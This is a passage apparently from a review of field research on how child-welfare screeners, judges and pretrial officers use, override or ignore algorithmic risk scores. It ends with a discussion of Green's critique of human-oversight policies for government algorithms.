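Research assistants timed each stage of the discussions. The researchers then grouped the workers' remarks into themes drawn from the transcripts, repeated the grouping independently and resolved their disagreements. They could tell speakers apart within a meeting, for example by their clothing, but could not identify the same person across meetings. A few talkative skeptics could therefore account for many of the remarks.

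When the score matched the team's view, the workers noted this and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that supported the team's decision. This habit leaves some mistakes uncaught. If a team wrongly thinks a family is safe and the score is also too low, the score makes the team more confident in its mistake.

Workers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. After one difficult discussion, a team saw an 8 and took it to mean that the case was as uncertain as it felt. Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". But the screen also showed the estimated chance of foster care within two years, which was below 5 percent for every score under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. An 8 was therefore a fairly clear sign of low risk. The workers missed this because they discussed the score but never the percentage.

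When a score contradicted the team, the workers usually looked for flaws in the score instead of reconsidering their decision. They gave three kinds of reason:

- **Old records.** One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' drug use were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.
- **Too much weight on one fact.** Workers suspected that the tool overreacted to parents' drinking. In one case, they thought alcohol had raised the score although the parents had been sober for two weeks.
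- **Missing context.** Workers defended four decisions to close a report by pointing out that the family was already seeing a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a drug counselor.

Many of these objections were reasonable, since the score left out the new allegation. But workers also assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, although this tool did not use parents' criminal records. A team could therefore dismiss a high score because they wrongly thought an arrest had raised it.

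Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, the team had planned to close an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. A score of 16 led one worker to argue that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team had planned to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, it alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Both times, the score prompted the team to look again at evidence it already had.

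The count of two changed decisions may understate the score's influence, because it includes only cases where the team had announced a decision before looking at the score. An undecided team could have followed the score without visibly changing its decision. The researchers also found no statistical relation between scores and decisions, but their estimate was imprecise. It is consistent with a ten-point increase in the score lowering the chance of investigation from 50 percent to about 27 percent, or raising it to about 64 percent.

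The county had only recently introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers would study the recordings. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

### Sitting beside Allegheny County's screeners

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, who had worked with the AFST for up to five years. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, only 7 of which led to a recommendation with the score, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with it. Most of their findings therefore come from what people told them.

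Screeners described overriding the score because of facts the model lacked. In one case, the score seemed high because of the father's history, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behavior by a visiting relative. Screeners also distrusted high scores for families with many earlier reports if the reports came from separated parents who kept reporting each other during a dispute.

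These examples support De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation that screeners coped with the computing fault by comparing the score with other information. The researchers did not follow up on the children, though, so the examples show that the overrides had plausible reasons, not that they were correct.

The workers knew little about how the score was calculated. The county publishes documents about the AFST but deliberately told them little about the model, so that they would not enter data in ways that produced the score they wanted. Screeners still bet on what the next score would be, and some calculated it with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected it. One worker was reluctant to select too many allegation types if this would unfairly raise the score, so the secrecy did not fully prevent workers from considering the score when they entered data.

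The workers' guesses about the model were often right but sometimes too simple. Many thought that more people on a report meant a higher score. Kawakami and colleagues point out that additional parents and alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but additional children lower it. The first version of the tool, however, displayed the highest score of any child on the report. If later versions did the same, the workers may have been right that larger families get higher scores on the screen, even though they misunderstood how the model treats additional children.

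Screeners also doubted that the score was relevant to their decision. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the AFST estimates the chance of removal from home over the next two years. A screener could accept that a teenager who skips school has a high chance of entering foster care and still see no reason to send an investigator this week. Some workers valued the two-year estimate in principle but did not know how to combine it with their own assessment of the child's current safety.

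All four supervisors and some screeners said the score helped when they were unsure. But like the Douglas County teams, they found middling scores hard to use, so the score probably helps most in uncertain cases where it is very high or very low.

### Judges who ignore a tool, and judges who cite it

Pennsylvania's criminal courts introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020 that judges hardly used. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about it, including 15 judges. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions to estimate the chance of a new conviction within three years of release. Judges never see the total. If a defendant's risk is low or high, they see "Additional Information", which is meant to prompt them to order a background report before sentencing. For everyone else, they see "NA".

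The judges overwhelmingly ignored the prompt. Pruss identifies three organizational causes. Counties already had their own habits about when to order background reports, the state's sentencing commission had removed much of the tool's content in response to criticism, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. She does not think general distrust of algorithms explains the result, because even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized this tool. The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentences.

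This tool could hardly have caused anchoring, because it gave judges no number and its message did not show whether a defendant's risk was low or high. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part, and she thinks they probably knew more about risk tools than most judges. If so, other judges may have given this tool even less attention.

A more hopeful theory is that a score can make judges question their first impressions. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to interviews with judges in three places that used the PSA. It drew on a 2007 model by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in which judges usually decide by intuition but can correct a mistaken hunch through deliberate reasoning. "Override" here means that a judge's reasoning overrules the hunch, not that the judge departs from the score. For example, a judge might feel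 that a defendant is dangerous, see a low score, and then notice that his record contains no violence.

The article does not test whether this happens. The judges described a tension between the statistical score and their wish to understand the defendant's life. They also used criminal records to judge how blameworthy someone was, which the PSA does not measure. The Douglas County transcripts are a rough test in a different setting, because the teams discussed each case before looking at the score. Teams took a second look at two cases because of the score, but they usually defended their first view.

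Esthappan found that judges also use scores to justify decisions. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, or 44 percent of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. The judges cited scores selectively to support harsher orders that helped them cope with heavy caseloads, their duty to protect the public and the threat of public criticism.

If judges mention a score mainly when it supports their decisions, their remarks in court will make it seem more influential than it is. A judge who orders electronic monitoring and cites a high score may have planned to order monitoring anyway.

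### Changes made before the judge sees the score

Some overrides happen before a score reaches the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and visited eight places. Most of the interviews were in Virginia, where pretrial officers prepare a bail score separate from the state's sentencing worksheet. The officers may formally override the tool's recommendation if they explain why in writing. Many pretrial workers said they also influenced the inputs or results in less formal ways, some of which leave no record.

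Officers can use their own judgment when they answer the question about employment. The training defines employment as at least 20 hours of work a week or being someone's main carer. One officer said that he also counted work off the books, because he thought the question was meant to find out whether a person's time was structured. A colleague who didn't count such work might give the same defendant a higher score.

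Agreement rates don't show these changes. Suppose officers adjust the inputs in 10 of 100 cases so that the tool recommends release instead of detention, and the judges then follow every recommendation. The court's records will show 100 percent agreement, even though the judges released 10 defendants whom the tool would have recommended detaining based on the original inputs.

The PSA avoids some of these problems because it needs no interview, but staff still have to decide which offenses count as violent. A manager in another state told Riley that counties there interpreted the same PSA factors differently.

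### Five working conditions that may matter

Field researchers have suggested several working conditions that could affect how officials use a score. The table shows which ones anyone has tested.

| Working condition | Tested or only proposed | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the underlying records | Proposed | Give the score's inputs to officials in some cases, chosen at random |
| A supervisor's approval to override | Partly tested, through missing flags | Require approval for only some high-scoring reports |
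| Blame for a lenient mistake | Partly tested, through Kentucky's recommendation | Publish judges' names with only some decisions |
| Limited capacity to investigate | Proposed | Compare similar reports in busy and quiet weeks |
| Experience before the tool | Measured, without random assignment | Assign reports at random to older and newer screeners |

Records let screeners find facts that contradict a score, as in the case of the father in jail. But officials who read the file without knowing what went into the score may count the same fact twice. For example, a screener who sees a score of 16 may become more concerned when she reads about an earlier investigation, without realizing that the score already includes it. Several Allegheny workers wanted to see the main factors behind each score, and one expected to take more notice of the score if they could. Showing the inputs might therefore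 increase the score's influence as well as help people find errors.

In Allegheny County, workers must explain in writing why they override the high-risk protocol. The designers hoped this would encourage reflection, but workers told Kawakami and colleagues that it was tedious and doubted that anyone used their explanations. Workers also knew that analysts discussed how often workers overrode the protocol at monthly meetings. Some said they occasionally followed it against their own judgment to avoid criticism.

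The computing fault provides a partial test. Screeners investigated reports somewhat less often when the flag was wrongly missing, but the flag, the approval and the paperwork occurred together, so researchers can't tell which of them affected the screeners' decisions.

Allegheny workers thought they had become less likely to disagree with the tool over time, whereas scores lost influence in Kentucky, Virginia and the western county. The monitoring may also explain this difference, because an agency that regularly checks its override rate may keep staff agreeing with the score without persuading them that it is useful.

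Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendation protected judges from blame when they released people. The judges Esthappan interviewed instead used scores to defend harsher decisions, so a score may protect a judge who wants to justify either choice. Hotline workers can be blamed whether or not they open an investigation. An Allegheny supervisor said caseworkers complained about investigations that supervisors had approved only because of the protocol. Caseworkers never see the score, so the supervisor could not easily explain those decisions to them.

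Some overrides seem to reflect limited staffing rather than a judgment about the family. Kawakami and colleagues watched one supervisor close a report with a score of 13 to spare caseworkers the extra work. One screener guessed that following the AFST every time would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers. None of these studies has measured how many overrides happen for this reason.

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova compared three groups of Allegheny screeners with different levels of experience, from December 2016 to December 2019. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the AFST arrived and at least 300 afterward. Another 16 joined after the AFST arrived and handled at least 300 each, and the remaining 49 were mostly temporary. The groups saw similar scores on average (13.3 for senior screeners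 and 13.0 for the others).

Newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than senior screeners' decisions did. Senior screeners investigated more families at every score, even after Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the type of allegation, the supervisor and the month. The researchers found no evidence that senior screeners were better at compensating for the computing fault.

Years of work without a score may have taught senior screeners to rely on the files. But they differ from newer staff in age and total experience, and supervisors said they sometimes gave senior screeners more complex cases. Senior screeners already investigated more families, so they had less room to increase investigations in response to high scores. The two groups had only 27 members in total, so a few people's habits could affect the result.

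If the difference is real, a score's influence will grow as older staff leave, even if nobody changes how they work. In Allegheny County, that could eventually widen the racial gap, because it would be larger if decisions followed the score alone.

### Do rules requiring human oversight give false assurance?

Agencies often defend risk scores by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this gives a false sense of security. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, ten of them about the AFST and criminal-justice risk tools. By human oversight, he means a person's judgment about an individual prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a score. His argument has four premises:

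1. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms in serious decisions as long as a person oversees those decisions.
2. This protects the public only if people can do what the policies expect, such as catching mistaken or biased predictions.
3. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The promise of oversight still makes flawed tools seem acceptable, and it lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto the officials who use them.

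Canada's rules, for example, illustrate the first premise by requiring a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. The second premise is persuasive if the purpose of involving a person is to prevent errors. A person's involvement may have other benefits, such as giving a defendant someone to address, but these don't make the decision more accurate.

The evidence on whether people can catch errors is more mixed than Green suggests. Laboratory participants could not tell good scores from bad ones, and about nine in ten of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the tool. Allegheny screeners, however, investigated families more often when a fault had made the families' scores too low, and those families were more likely to need services. Grimon and Mills describe their Colorado trial as evidence that human oversight of algorithms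 can make decisions more efficient and fairer. But the trial compared teams with and without a score, so it is better evidence on whether a score can help people than on whether people can catch its mistakes.

People seem to oversee a score better when they know relevant facts that it leaves out and have time to consider them. An Allegheny screener can phone the child's school, while a bail judge may have only a few minutes to decide. A rule that only requires a person to make the decision applies equally to both, so Green is right that such a rule guarantees little, even though some people can correct some errors.

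The Allegheny fault also supports his concern that human oversight can leave a flawed tool in place. The fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the AFST's launch. Screeners compensated for many of the wrong scores, which may have made the fault harder to notice. The workers whom Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed said that when they reported doubts about a score, they usually got a reply explaining why the score was right. Some had stopped giving feedback.

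There is less evidence that human oversight reduces public scrutiny, and Pennsylvania's sentencing tool is a counterexample. Judges there kept the final decision, but the sentencing commission still received more than 100 public statements about the tool between 2017 and 2019, most of them strongly critical. The commission also paid for an outside audit and changed the tool several times.

Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then submit the justification for public review and approval. Pennsylvania had extensive public review but lacked evidence about how judges would respond. The outside auditors assumed in their forecasts that courts would fully adopt the tool. A small trial in a few courtrooms before July 2020 might have shown that judges would ignore the words "Additional Information".
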